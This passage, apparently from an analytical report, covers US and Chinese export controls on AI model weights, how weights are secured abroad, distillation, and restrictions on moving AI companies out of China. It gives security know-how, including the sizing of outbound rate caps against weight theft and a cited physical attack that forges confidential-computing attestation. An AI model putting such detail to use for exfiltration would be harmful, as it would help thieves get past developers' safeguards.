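| Formulas for sharing development costs | Tax law |
| One company owning the group's intellectual property | Tax law and commercial convenience |
| Access limited by nationality | Export law |
| Access limited by place | Export law, privacy law and company policy |
| Access limited by role | Mainly security, though it also helps with export compliance |

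Limits by role are the easiest to run, because an engineer who maintains a billing system does not need model weights, whatever her nationality. Limits by nationality require a company to collect sensitive personal data and keep it up to date. HSF Kramer notes that Anthropic changed its privacy policy during the June dispute to allow it to collect citizenship and nationality data.

### An example in three countries

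A fictional AI developer in San Francisco has 1,000 staff, 250 of them foreign persons. It owns a research subsidiary in London with 200 staff. It also owns 60 percent of an engineering affiliate in Bengaluru with 300 staff, and an Indian software group owns the other 40 percent. The parent owns all the intellectual property and pays the London and Bengaluru companies for their work.

Under ordinary rules, the parent exports its training code when the London office copies it. If the Bengaluru office then copies the code from London's server, that is a reexport from the United Kingdom to India. Neither transfer normally needs a license, because the code isn't on the control list.

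Suppose someone adds a design file that BIS controls for India but not for the United Kingdom. The London office can copy it, but the Bengaluru office needs a license or an exception. An Indian citizen on a work visa in San Francisco may also need one, even though colleagues in the same office can open the file freely. The parent company would benefit from keeping the file in a separate folder with its own access list.

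Code can also become subject to US law by passing through the United States. If staff in London write a new program without using controlled American technology, US rules may not cover it while it stays in London. Once they upload it to a server in California, it is in the United States, and sending it on to Bengaluru is an export. British and Indian export laws may also apply to transfers out of those countries.

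The parent can usually send model weights to both affiliates without a license. It might still decide not to give the Bengaluru affiliate a copy, because an outside company owns 40 percent of that business. All 1,500 people can use the hosted model, and BIS has traditionally not considered that kind of use an export.

Then the parent receives an order like that of June 12, covering its newest model.

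| Transfer | Ordinary rules | Under the order |
|---|---|---|
| General training code goes to Bengaluru | Usually no license | Probably no change, since the order names only the model |
| Weights go from San Francisco to London | Usually no license | License |
| Weights go from London to Bengaluru | Usually no license | License |
| Indian citizen on a work visa opens the weights in San Francisco | Usually no license | License |
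| Green card holder opens the weights in San Francisco | No license | No license |
| British researcher in London uses the hosted model | No license | License, if Commerce is right that access is an export |
| American on assignment in London uses the hosted model | No license | Probably the same, because London is a foreign destination |

If the parent follows Commerce's reading, 750 people lose access to the model: the 250 foreign persons in San Francisco and everyone in the two foreign offices. Checking nationality alone wouldn't be enough to comply, because the order also covers destinations.

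The order restricts transfers and doesn't plainly require the London subsidiary to delete weights it has already lawfully received. But giving another researcher access to the file could count as a new release, so the parent would probably lock it until it had an answer from BIS.

The effect of a partial exemption like the one of June 26 would depend on who counts as the parent's employee. The 250 foreign staff in San Francisco clearly would, bringing the number of staff with access back to 1,000. The 200 in London work for a separate company, so the parent would want written confirmation that the exemption includes them. The 300 in Bengaluru have a weaker claim because their employer has an outside shareholder. The London researchers would have a stronger claim if the parent employed them directly, but the group might then have to change its tax arrangements.

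The coding assistant in the Bengaluru office may still be sending every request to the newest model. The parent company has to find that setting and switch the tool to an older model before the deadline, which in Anthropic's case was 90 minutes away.

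## Controls on model weights and their security abroad

A developer can train a model in Texas and answer a customer in Jakarta without sending the weights to Asia. But many developers store copies of the weights abroad because a nearby data center responds faster, some customers have to keep their data in their own country, and no single region has enough chips for everyone. In its January 2025 rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security accepted that American developers may need to store models abroad to serve foreign customers well. It also warned that any copy outside the United States adds some risk of theft, even in an allied country with good export controls.

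### Where the copies sit and who can reach them

During training, the developer saves the weights at intervals so that a crash doesn't destroy months of work. When training ends, it chooses a final version, usually compresses it, and sends the file to each region that will serve customers. Software there loads the weights from storage into the chips' memory. If 100 racks in a data center each run the model independently, the site holds at least 100 copies in memory, plus the file on disk.

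The developer doesn't always control these copies. According to the user guide for Bedrock, Amazon's service for using other companies' models, Amazon copies each model into accounts that its own team runs in every region. The developer can't access those accounts, so it relies on Amazon to guard the copies. A developer that rents whole servers instead can run its own software and hold its own encryption keys, but the cloud company still controls the machines.

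The table shows who could reach the weights if an American developer rented an American cloud company's servers in a Malaysian-owned building in Johor.

| Party | How it could reach the weights | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's engineers | Opening the stored files | Access permissions, approval by a second person |
| Cloud company | Administering the servers | Contract, keys that only the developer holds |
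| Landlord | Entering the server halls | Locked cages, cameras, encrypted disks |
| Technicians and guards | Opening or removing a machine | Background checks, escorts, tamper alarms |
| Malaysian government | A court order or seizure of the machines | Local law, keys kept in another country |

The host government is the hardest of these to plan for because it can lawfully order the data center's landlord to let officials in and the developer's local staff to help them. Keeping the encryption keys in another country protects the weights on a disk that someone removes, but a server running the model has readable weights in its memory. A French developer with a copy of its weights in Virginia faces the same risk from the US government.

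### Classification 4E091

The January 2025 entry, 4E091, covered the unpublished weights of models that took at least 10^26 computing operations to train. An H100 can do about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second. If it averages 40 percent of that in practice:

10^26 ÷ (990 × 10^12 × 0.4) = about 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or 70 million chip-hours

A cluster of 10,000 H100s would need about 290 days to reach the threshold. BIS knew of no published model at that level when it wrote the rule. The count included later training, such as fine-tuning, but not collecting and preparing data.

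BIS did not control published weights, partly because small companies and safety researchers depend on them. It also exempted any closed model trained with less computing power than a developer would need to match the best published model, reasoning that people would have little reason to steal a model worse than one they could download. The control could therefore have covered fewer models each time someone published a better one. A Chinese developer could have exempted some American models by publishing a strong model of its own. The law firm Perkins Coie points out that a closed model built on a published one could still fall under the control if its developer added enough training.

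The entry also applied to weights from foreign developers. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explain that a new foreign direct product rule covered certain models trained abroad on chips made with American technology or equipment. A Korean company that had never sent its model to the United States could have needed an American license to send it to Brazil.

Exporting weights to any destination required a license, but there was an exception for companies that were headquartered, or whose ultimate parent was headquartered, in the United States or one of 18 allies. These companies could hold weights without a license anywhere outside Macau and the D:5 countries if the storage site met security conditions.

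| Who would receive the weights | Position under the January 2025 rule |
|---|---|
| American cloud company's subsidiary in Johor | No license, if the site met the security conditions |
| German company's subsidiary in Singapore | No license, on the same conditions |
| Malaysian company in Johor | License, with a presumption of denial |
| Chinese group's subsidiary in Frankfurt | License, with a presumption of denial |
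| American company's subsidiary in Shanghai | License |

The rule exempted deemed exports to permanent employees of companies based in the United States or the 18 allies, so a Chinese citizen employed permanently by a San Francisco developer could have accessed the weights without a license. BIS also put no new restrictions on customers' use of hosted models.

BIS told American cloud companies to treat it as a red flag if the American subsidiary of, say, an Indian group used their servers to train a model above the threshold. BIS worried that the subsidiary might send the weights to its parent without a license, and the cloud company could be liable for helping.

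### The security conditions

AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025) reproduces the text of the conditions, which is unusually specific. A foreign site that stored covered weights had to meet requirements based on FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest baseline for cloud services that handle unclassified data. An accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms couldn't have windows, and the operator needed ways to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

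The weights had to be stored on dedicated devices that held no other organization's data. People who had worked for the Chinese government, its military or a company on the Entity List couldn't enter the data center unescorted. Those who had worked for any other Chinese company needed extra vetting. This test was based on employment history, so it applied to an American who had worked for a Chinese ministry but not to a Chinese citizen who had only ever worked at Google.

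One condition limited how fast data could leave. Weights are a much larger file than the answers customers receive, so a cap can slow theft of the weights without slowing the answers. Operators had to work out the rate each connection needed and cap it there. If someone could still extract the weights within six months under that cap, the connection could offer only a narrow set of functions, such as answering questions or fine-tuning.

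Suppose a model has a trillion weights that take up one byte each. Six months is about 15.8 million seconds, so:

1,000,000,000,000 bytes ÷ 15,800,000 seconds = about 63,000 bytes a second

An ordinary 10-gigabit connection could send the whole file in less than 14 minutes. At 63,000 bytes a second, a thief would have to go unnoticed for half a year to copy it. But 63,000 bytes is only about 10,000 English words, and a site with thousands of simultaneous users sends more than that every second, so most commercial services would have had to accept the narrower connection.

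No company had to comply, because BIS announced two days before the main compliance date that it wouldn't enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations, and Pillsbury says companies have to judge the risk themselves in the meantime.

### What the law still restricts

In November 2026 BIS removed 4E091, the control on model weights, along with that control's foreign direct product rule and the license exception that carried the security conditions, according to Holland & Knight. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept the worldwide foreign direct product rule for chips. BIS therefore still claims authority over an Nvidia chip in Paris, but a French developer's model no longer falls under that authority just because it was trained on the chip.

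Unpublished weights on an American server are still subject to the EAR. A developer needs a license to send them to Iran, to a company on the Entity List, or to anyone it knows will use them for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. But an American developer could apparently send its best model to an unlisted online retailer in Hangzhou for ordinary commercial use without a license, so its own commercial interests are a stronger barrier to such a transfer than export law.

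Some chip rules also restrict weights indirectly. For example, the H200 license terms restrict sharing weights, and the remote access rule covers customers that supply models to Chinese companies.

BIS could also restrict weights again quickly. Commerce's June 2026 order to Anthropic, quoted in a Bloomberg report carried by The Straits Times, took effect the day it arrived. Mayer Brown suggests a more orderly method. BIS could put models with certain technical features into 0Y521, a holding category for items it has decided to control but hasn't yet given a permanent entry. Every developer would then know which models were controlled, whereas a letter binds only the company that receives it.

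### How companies protect weights abroad

The usual scale for this kind of security comes from *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Lahav and colleagues for RAND, an American research institute. It has five levels, defined by the attackers a system should be able to stop. SL1 should stop amateurs, and SL3 should stop criminal gangs and insiders. SL4 should stop the routine operations of leading state hackers, and SL5 most of their top-priority operations. RAND thought SL5 wasn't yet achievable and would probably require help from national security agencies.

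Developers have also published their own security standards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes more than 100 security controls, including approval by two people for access to weights and limits on outgoing data much like those in the January 2025 rule. The standard was meant to stop criminals, corporate spies and most insiders, but Anthropic did not promise that it would stop the most sophisticated insiders or a state that specifically targeted the company. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, revised in February 2025, refers to RAND's security levels and recommends higher ones for models that could automate AI research.

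Governments outside the export control system ask for some of the same measures. The European Union's voluntary *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) calls for a register of every device and location that holds a leading model's weights. It also calls for the weights to be encrypted in storage and in transit, though signatories can substitute equivalent measures. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to publish how they secure unreleased weights.

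These documents mostly describe company-wide policy. An outsider can't learn from them how well a particular site in Abu Dhabi or Johor is guarded, and developers have good reason not to publish that. Customers and host governments therefore have to take much of a site's security on trust.

Ordinary encryption protects weights on a disk or in transit, but chips have to decrypt the weights to use them. In May 2024 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that weights couldn't yet be encrypted while in use. For the UAE, Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a separate part of the data center with tighter limits on who could enter.

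Confidential computing is meant to close this gap. The processor and AI chip set aside a protected area that the site operator's software can't read, and the hardware produces a signed report of what is running there. The developer's key server, which can be in another country, checks this report before releasing the key that decrypts the weights. The weights are readable only inside the protected area. Nvidia has built this into its data center chips since the H100, but developers seldom say which of their foreign sites use it.

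Confidential computing works less well against someone who can open the machine. In *TEE.fail* (2025), Chuang, Seto and colleagues built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory. They used it to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD systems, which let them forge the signed reports used to verify that a machine is protected. They showed that this could undermine Nvidia's protection too. A developer's key server could then send the key for decrypting the weights to an unprotected machine. Intel and AMD say their technology isn't meant to stop physical attacks. Locks and background checks therefore still matter at a foreign site, even if the cryptography is excellent.

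**Government conditions.** The general conditions are gone, but the US government can still attach security terms to individual licenses. It did so for G42 and Humain in November 2025, although its announcement described the terms only as "rigorous" security and reporting requirements.

According to Pillsbury's summary, the security conditions on H200 licenses for China cover the physical security of the chips and the screening of remote users. They would do little to stop someone from copying a model over the network.

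American cloud companies usually need no license for chips in Malaysia, so BIS usually has no license to attach conditions to. The January 2025 rule also favored these companies, but it would have required them to secure a site before storing covered weights there.

### Do export limits make weights safer?

BIS's main argument for 4E091 was that a theft of weights can't be undone, because a thief can copy a stolen model, unlike a stolen server, and immediately send it anywhere. BIS gave the hypothetical example of a terrorist organization that gains permanent use of everything an advanced model can do. On this view, the government should keep weights in countries with good law enforcement, at companies it can punish.

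The best argument for restricting model weights abroad is that fewer copies mean fewer places to attack. RAND also recommended keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems. But these points support limiting the number of copies and who can reach them, and restricting by country is only a rough substitute for that. Ten sites in Germany could easily be riskier than one in Singapore, and the server's country may make no difference to a remote attacker.

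The best-known leaks probably came from people who had been trusted with access, and had little to do with foreign data centers. In 2023 someone posted Meta's LLaMA weights online after Meta had shared them with researchers. In 2024 Mistral, a French developer, said that an employee of one of its early customers had leaked a model. Linwei Ding, a Google engineer, copied confidential files about the company's AI chips and software, but not model weights, while working in California. A jury convicted him of economic espionage in January 2026.

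These cases support background checks and access limits. The January 2025 rule would have required both abroad, but not for a developer that kept its weights in the United States. A site in Johor could therefore have faced stricter security requirements than the Texas site where the developer trained the model.

Nobody can say whether 4E091 would have prevented thefts, because BIS never enforced it. There is also no public count of copies of leading models by location, or of attempted thefts by country.

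Critics of export limits argue nearly the opposite, that the limits put weights at greater risk. One version of the argument is that the limits spread copies of the weights to more places. Foreign demand does spread copies, as Microsoft's hosting of other developers' models in the UAE suggests, but Microsoft would have wanted to serve those customers even without chip controls.

The controls could increase or reduce the number of copies of closed models' weights kept abroad. Suppose a Malaysian bank can't get a license for servers it might have used to run a published model, which has no secret weights to steal. If the bank subscribes to a closed American model instead, the cloud company has more reason to keep a copy in Johor. But if Malaysian-owned data centers can't get chips, developers have fewer places to put a copy. The Malaysian license requirement is less than three weeks old, so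 there are no data yet on which effect is larger.

Another version of the argument is that a shortage of chips makes stealing model weights more attractive. At $2 per chip-hour, the 70 million hours in the earlier example would cost $140 million. Stealing the weights would avoid that expense, and a company that can't get enough chips may have no legal way to do the training at all.

But a thief also needs chips to run the model. A Chinese company that wanted to serve 100 million users with stolen weights would need many chips, so chip controls reduce what the theft is worth to it. An intelligence service that wanted the model for hacking might need only a few racks. The argument about incentives seems stronger for spies than for companies, but spies would presumably want the weights of the best American models even if China could buy all the chips it wanted.

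No public evidence links a particular attempt to steal weights to the chip controls. Smuggling suggests that some Chinese companies will break the law to get more computing power, but it doesn't show that they would break into a developer's servers. There are good reasons to keep fewer, better guarded copies of the weights, but the evidence that a country's place on an American list makes its copies safer is weak. The claim that chip controls increase theft is plausible but has even less evidence.

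### Why guarding the weights doesn't stop distillation

Companies can also imitate a model without taking its weights. In distillation, a developer sends a stronger model many questions, collects the answers and trains its own model on them. The resulting model is usually weaker than the original, but distillation can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch.

On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and isn't illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models to build competitors. Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) says Chinese officials reportedly defended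 distillation as a standard technique in talks that July.

Sources disagree about how much distillation has helped Chinese developers. An unnamed US official told Reuters that Washington considers it the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. Both accounts come from interested parties, since the US government has reason to blame distillation and people close to the developers have reason to play it down. Outsiders would need the companies' training records to settle the question.

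The security measures that protect weights would be unlikely to detect distillation. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic said that DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. If each answer was 4,000 bytes long, they would total 64 billion bytes, about 6 percent of the trillion-byte model in the earlier example. Spread over six months, that is about 4,000 bytes a second, far below the rate at which the January 2025 rule would have required a narrower connection. Distillation requires only answers to questions, which a narrower connection could still have carried.

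The location of the weights does not prevent remote use either. A company in Beijing can query a model in Virginia through an intermediary in Singapore. Requiring a license for hosted access would address this more directly, but would depend on the contested theory that using a model is an export. It would also do little to stop customers who lie about who they are.

Anthropic argues that distillation strengthens the case for chip controls, because training on millions of another model's answers still takes advanced chips. That is true, but a shortage of chips also gives developers more reason to copy others' research instead of doing their own. Developers can make copying harder by checking customers' identities, looking for accounts that ask similar questions in bulk, and hiding the model's step-by-step reasoning. Each measure also inconveniences honest customers, some of whom send millions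 of questions for ordinary reasons.

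## China's restrictions on moving AI companies and technology abroad

A Beijing AI company that moves to Singapore can improve its access to American chips and investors. But it first has to move its technology, data, engineers and shares out of China, and Chinese law can restrict each of these transfers. The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's economic planning agency, and the Ministry of Commerce share much of the work of applying these restrictions.

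| What leaves China | Main control | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, code and know-how | Technology export catalogue | Ministry of Commerce, Ministry of Science and Technology |
| Personal and "important" data | Data export rules | Cyberspace Administration |
| Investment, and the staff and assets that go with it | Outbound investment regulations | NDRC, Ministry of Commerce |
| Ownership of a Chinese business | Foreign investment security review | NDRC, Ministry of Commerce |

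### The technology catalogue

The basic definition of a technology export comes from the 2001 regulations on technology trade (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*) issued by the State Council, China's cabinet. It covers any transfer of technology out of China through trade, investment or technical cooperation, including patent licenses, trade secrets and technical services.

This definition depends on location, whereas the US deemed export rule depends on nationality. On its face, a Beijing company can show its code to a Canadian employee in its Beijing office without exporting anything. But sending the code to a Chinese employee in Singapore is an export, even if both offices belong to the same group.

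According to *技术出口目录修订（上篇）* (2026), by the Beijing law firm Jincheng Tongda & Neal, companies can't export technologies that China's technology export catalogue prohibits and need a license for those it restricts. They only have to register the contract for other technologies. The government revises the catalogue often. In July 2025 it added a battery technology and removed three other entries, according to Xinhua's *China revises catalog of technologies subject to export controls* (2025).

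On October 16, 2026, the two ministries proposed a much larger revision that would add 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI, according to Xie and Huang's *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》* (2026). It would prohibit exports of six of the AI technologies and restrict exports of the other 17. The prohibited ones include tools that generate malicious code, models trained on "core data" (the most sensitive category in Chinese data law) and high-performance agents built mainly for defense or critical infrastructure, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026). The revision was still a draft in mid-November.

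For large models, the draft restricts "core technology" if the model meets any one of three conditions:

- Its developer used at least 10^26 computing operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion parameters.
- It meets a test of world-leading ability, which The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026) describes as a top-ten ranking on measures such as performance and usage.

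Core technology includes weights, important checkpoints, source code, architecture designs and methods for faster training. BIS used the same 10^26 figure in its own control on weights, but removed that control a month after China proposed this one. KSL's *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* lists Moonshot's Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max among the models with more than 2 trillion parameters.

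A separate entry restricts models trained on "important data", meaning data whose leak could endanger national security, the economy or public safety. Exporting such a model may be a problem even if the data never leave China. A model is exempt if important data make up no more than 0.1 percent of its training data and it meets other conditions, such as not reproducing those data in its answers. If the share is measured in tokens (the pieces of text that models process), the limit for a model trained on 20 trillion tokens would be 20 billion.

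The announcement's registration requirement already applies. Since October 16, companies have had to register with the Ministry of Commerce before exporting any technology in the draft, including exports they had started but not finished. According to the ministry's questions and answers, reprinted in ITHome's *商务部回应《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟增列人工智能等技术* (2026), this covers selling the technology, licensing it for use abroad, and any change that makes a foreign party its owner or actual controller. A founder could therefore have to register the sale of a company to a foreign buyer even if no files leave China. Registration gives the ministry a chance to object before the deal closes, though it isn't a license.

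### Which ways of selling a model count as exports

The ministry has explained how it would treat the common ways of offering a restricted Chinese model abroad.

| What the company does | Position under the draft |
|---|---|
| Answers foreign customers from servers in China, through an app or developer service | Not a technology export |
| Installs the model on a foreign customer's servers | Export; needs a license |
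| Installs it on the company's own cloud abroad | Export; can qualify for an automatic license |
| Publishes it as open source | Automatic license |
| Uses technology already in published papers or open-source code | Outside the controls |

China's position on hosted models is close to BIS's old advice on cloud computing and the opposite of the Commerce Department's June 2026 order to Anthropic. A Shanghai developer can freely sell a model's answers to a bank in Jakarta, but it may need a license to put a closed model on servers that another company runs, such as Amazon's cloud.

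The treatment of open source is more puzzling. A developer could apparently get an automatic license to publish its weights for anyone to use, even if it might not get a license to sell them to an American company. But publishing the weights doesn't release the training code or the team's unpublished methods, which a company buying an AI developer usually wants too.

DeepSeek and MiniMax have already registered and completed open-source releases and foreign licensing, according to *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster. That suggests registration hasn't yet blocked ordinary business, although the account has an interest in presenting the policy as mild.

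### When engineers and founders leave

The State Council's regulations on outbound investment, which took effect on July 1, 2026, also restrict the transfer of technical expertise. Article 13 bars investors from transferring restricted technology without permission by sending technical staff abroad, giving technical guidance or arranging training, according to the translation in the newsletter Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *China’s ODI Rules Just Changed* (2026) says this closes a gap, because earlier oversight focused on formal contracts and deliveries of source code.

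Suppose a company moves 30 engineers from Beijing to its new Singapore office and tells them to leave their laptops behind. If they rebuild a restricted training system from memory, the company may have transferred it without permission. The case is much less clear if they use the same general skills to build something better, because the regulations don't define the boundary between an engineer's experience and the company's technology.

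The regulations also treat individuals living in China as investors. A founder who sets up a Cayman Islands holding company may therefore have to follow procedures that previously applied mainly to companies, though the detailed rules for individuals aren't final. Article 15 adds a security review of outbound investments and of later sales of the assets. Morrison Foerster warns that the review could cover deals entirely between foreign companies, and perhaps deals that have already closed.

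Fines range from 0.1 to 1 percent of the investment. That would be $2 million to $20 million on a $2 billion investment, but almost nothing on a founder's first payment into an empty Cayman company. An order to sell the shares or a ban of up to three years on investing abroad is a much stronger deterrent.

On August 21, 2026, the NDRC published draft measures for implementing the regulations (Allen & Gledhill, *China’s NDRC seeks public comments on revised Measures*, 2026). Under the draft, investors would have to immediately report any foreign demand for technology, data or asset sales that threatens China's interests (MLex, *China plans outbound-investment reporting on foreign data, technology demands*, 2026).

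Some founders can't travel freely. Bloomberg's *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* reported in September 2026 that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now need approval for even short trips abroad. Restrictions on leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek began earlier that year. These accounts come from unnamed sources, and the ministry Bloomberg contacted did not respond.

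### Reviews of data and foreign ownership

A company that moves its servers abroad may also be exporting data. Under rules the Cyberspace Administration issued in March 2024, an ordinary company needs a security assessment before it sends important data abroad, or personal data on more than a million people in a year. For sensitive personal data, the threshold is 10,000 people. Smaller transfers often need only a standard contract, and some need no procedure at all. A company can avoid most of these requirements by keeping Chinese users' records in China, but it then needs someone there to run the service.

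China's foreign investment security review covers direct and indirect foreign purchases of Chinese businesses. According to *The Meta-Manus deal* (Zhou, 2026), a buyer must file before taking control of a company in a sensitive field, such as key technologies or important internet services. Control can mean owning more than half of the shares, or a smaller stake that gives the buyer enough influence over personnel, finance or technology. The three stages of review can take 15, 30 and 60 business days, about five months in total, and officials can extend the last stage. If officials prohibit a deal that has closed, they can order the parties to undo it.

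Beijing can also discourage foreign capital without a formal review. Quartz (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Chinese agencies told Moonshot and StepFun, another AI developer, to refuse American investment unless they had clearance, and that ByteDance faced similar limits.

### Beijing's reasons and its critics

The Commerce Ministry says the catalogue revision is meant to keep AI safe and under human control and isn't aimed at any country. It points out that other large economies also control such technology. In Xinhua's *司法部、国家发展改革委、商务部负责人就《国务院关于对外投资的规定》答记者问* (2026), officials attributed the investment regulations to geopolitical risk and the need for a proper law in place of scattered departmental rules, and called the regulations' countermeasures defensive. The NDRC justified its August draft by citing foreign governments that demand data or force Chinese investors to sell their stakes,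 according to Caixin's *China’s Draft Outbound Investment Rules Target Individuals, Tighten Oversight* (2026).

Ryan Etzcorn, a consultant at Ankura China Advisors, told The Straits Times that the catalogue proposal was "more than routine maintenance" because it targeted industries in which China has a growing edge. The safety argument is convincing for malicious code but less so for 2-trillion-parameter models, because the draft makes it easy to publish their weights, which nobody can take back. For these models, the draft looks better designed to keep companies and unpublished methods Chinese than to keep dangerous abilities from spreading.

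Critics of the investment regulations object most to their vagueness. Tracking People's Daily argues that Beijing could use them to stop a foreign company from moving its suppliers or skilled staff out of China. China Money Network's *China Strengthens Oversight on Overseas Investments in Key Tech Sectors* (2026) reports the economist Alicia Garcia-Herrero's concern that Europe could lose access to Chinese AI expertise. But James Zimmerman, chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in China, thought it too early to say that companies would rethink their Chinese partnerships.

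### Manus

Butterfly Effect, the startup behind the AI agent Manus, was founded in 2022 and had offices in Beijing and Wuhan. Manus, launched in March 2025, carries out tasks such as browsing the web and writing reports. The American venture firm Benchmark led a $75 million investment in the company that spring. In the summer the company rebranded as Singaporean and laid off staff in China, according to ChinaTechNews' *Facebook parent Meta to unwind US$2 billion Manus AI deal* (2026). It kept only core technical staff and stopped serving China, according to media reports cited in Global Times' *Manus builds China team, pushes for domestic comeback after Meta acquisition unwound* (2026).

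Meta announced on December 29, 2025 that it was buying Manus, for about $2 billion. On January 8, China's Commerce Ministry announced an assessment of the deal (Digital Policy Alert, *Office of the Foreign Investment Security Review Mechanism issued prohibition decision*, 2026). Beijing reportedly also stopped two of the founders from leaving China. By April, Meta had paid for Manus and absorbed its staff.

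On April 27, 2026, the NDRC's security review office prohibited Meta's acquisition of Manus and told the parties to withdraw. The order was one sentence long and did not name Meta, according to OPB's *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026).

The order gave no reasons, so lawyers have had to infer them. Zhou thinks officials were worried about losing agent technology, data and engineers to an American competitor, and that they saw the move to Singapore as an attempt to avoid Chinese rules. The law firm O'Melveny notes that the order referred to the Manus "project" instead of a particular company, which suggests the NDRC was looking past the corporate structure.

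It is debatable whether buying a Singapore-based company is a foreign investment in China. Meta could have argued that it isn't, because Manus had closed its Chinese business. China could answer that the technology was developed there and that an indirect purchase counts. Manus would probably have been considered Singaporean under the US test for chips, which is based on a company's current headquarters. China seems to have looked mainly at where Manus's technology and founders came from.

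The founders' presence in China may have mattered as much as the legal argument. If they and all their engineers had already settled abroad, and the investors had no business interests in China, Beijing would have had fewer ways to enforce its order against a Singaporean company and its American buyer.

In June 2026, early investors including Tencent, HSG and ZhenFund were planning to buy Manus back from Meta for $2 billion. The Business Times' *Manus original investors plan to buy back AI firm from Meta* (2026) reported that Manus was considering becoming a joint venture incorporated in China. By August, Tencent and other original shareholders had bought the company back, according to Caixin's *Manus恢复独立公司运营 腾讯等原股东向Meta购回Manus* (2026). Manus told some users that it would delete data they had created since Meta's purchase, citing unspecified regulatory requirements.

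Manus announced on September 1 that it was independent again from its American owner, Meta, with its founders still in charge. It then began hiring a team to build products for China, a market it had left. In October it raised more than $500 million in a round led by the investment firms Boyu Capital and IDG Capital, according to Boursorama's *La start-up d'IA Manus lève plus de 500 millions de dollars* (2026). Earlier reports had valued it at $4 billion, twice what Meta paid. It was still based in Singapore, where its two founders had attended a launch event in September.

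### TikTok's recommendation algorithm

In August 2020, after the Trump administration threatened to ban TikTok unless ByteDance sold the app's American business, China added technology for recommending content based on users' data to the restricted part of its export-control catalogue. ByteDance then needed Beijing's permission to sell its algorithm to an American buyer. The American and Chinese governments later settled on a license instead of a complete sale.

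A 2024 US law required ByteDance to give up control of TikTok in the United States and barred cooperation on the recommendation algorithm after the sale. After talks in Madrid in September 2025, a Chinese cyberspace official said the two countries had agreed on an arrangement that included licensing the algorithm, and that China would review the technology export under its own law.

TikTok's new American joint venture took over on January 22, 2026. Oracle, the investment firm Silver Lake and MGX of Abu Dhabi each own 15 percent. ByteDance kept 19.9 percent, just under the 20 percent that counts as foreign control under the US law, and other investors own the rest.

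| Question | What is publicly known |
|---|---|
| What did ByteDance license? | The recommendation algorithm and related intellectual property |
| What did it transfer? | Responsibility for US user data, content moderation and the US version of the algorithm |
| What did it keep? | A minority stake, and businesses such as advertising and e-commerce |
| Who runs the algorithm in the US? | The joint venture, which retrains it on US data in Oracle's cloud |
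| Who owns the original technology? | Apparently ByteDance, since it licensed the technology |

It is therefore fairly clear who controls the venture day to day, but not how independent it will be in the long term. The full license isn't public, so outsiders can't tell whether ByteDance can end the license, who owns improvements, or whether the venture depends on ByteDance for new versions. If ByteDance keeps supplying updates, critics can argue that this is the cooperation Congress prohibited. If it doesn't, the American and global versions will probably diverge.

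Beijing accepted foreign use of TikTok's Chinese algorithm but rejected foreign ownership of a Chinese-founded company in a separate case. TikTok was part of a wider trade negotiation, however, so a startup may not get a deal approved just by offering a license instead of a sale.

### American limits on investment

US investment rules give Chinese founders another reason to relocate. Since January 2025, the Treasury Department has barred Americans from certain investments in Chinese companies that develop AI, chips or quantum technology, and required them to report others. For AI, the general prohibition begins at 10^25 training operations, a tenth of China's draft threshold. Most serious model developers would exceed the US threshold. At the rates in the earlier H100 example, reaching it would take 7 million chip-hours, or about $14 million at $2 an hour.

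The test of whether a company is Chinese is broader than the headquarters test. A company counts as Chinese if it is incorporated or headquartered in China, if it mainly does business there, or if Chinese parties together hold at least half of its shares, votes or board power. Chinese citizens count toward that half wherever they live, unless they are also US citizens or permanent residents. The rule can also cover a foreign parent company that earns or spends most of its money through a Chinese AI business.

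| Company with its headquarters in Singapore | Headquarters test for chips | Treasury's 2025 investment rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese citizens own 60% | Not Chinese | Chinese |
| Chinese citizens own 40%, with 40% of votes and board power | Not Chinese | Not Chinese on ownership |
| Same ownership, but most spending goes through a Beijing AI subsidiary | Not Chinese | Covered because of the subsidiary |

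Semafor reported in 2025, before Meta became involved with Manus, that the US Treasury had asked Benchmark about its investment in the company. Benchmark's lawyers had reportedly concluded that these rules allowed the investment, partly because Manus built its agent on other companies' models instead of training its own.

In October 2026, the Treasury moved to widen US curbs on outbound investment, with measures covering AI, chip and biotech deals in China and Russia (Stan, 2026, *Outbound investment rule widens US curbs on China AI and chip deals*). A startup raising money now would have to check its status under both the new text and the 2025 definition used here.

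### A startup that wants to leave Beijing

Three Chinese citizens founded a hypothetical AI company in Beijing and own 70 percent of it. A Singaporean fund owns the rest. The company has trained a model with 500 billion parameters, using 3 × 10^25 operations, and has 1.5 million Chinese users. It wants to raise money from a California fund, obtain Nvidia's newest chips and eventually sell itself to an American buyer.

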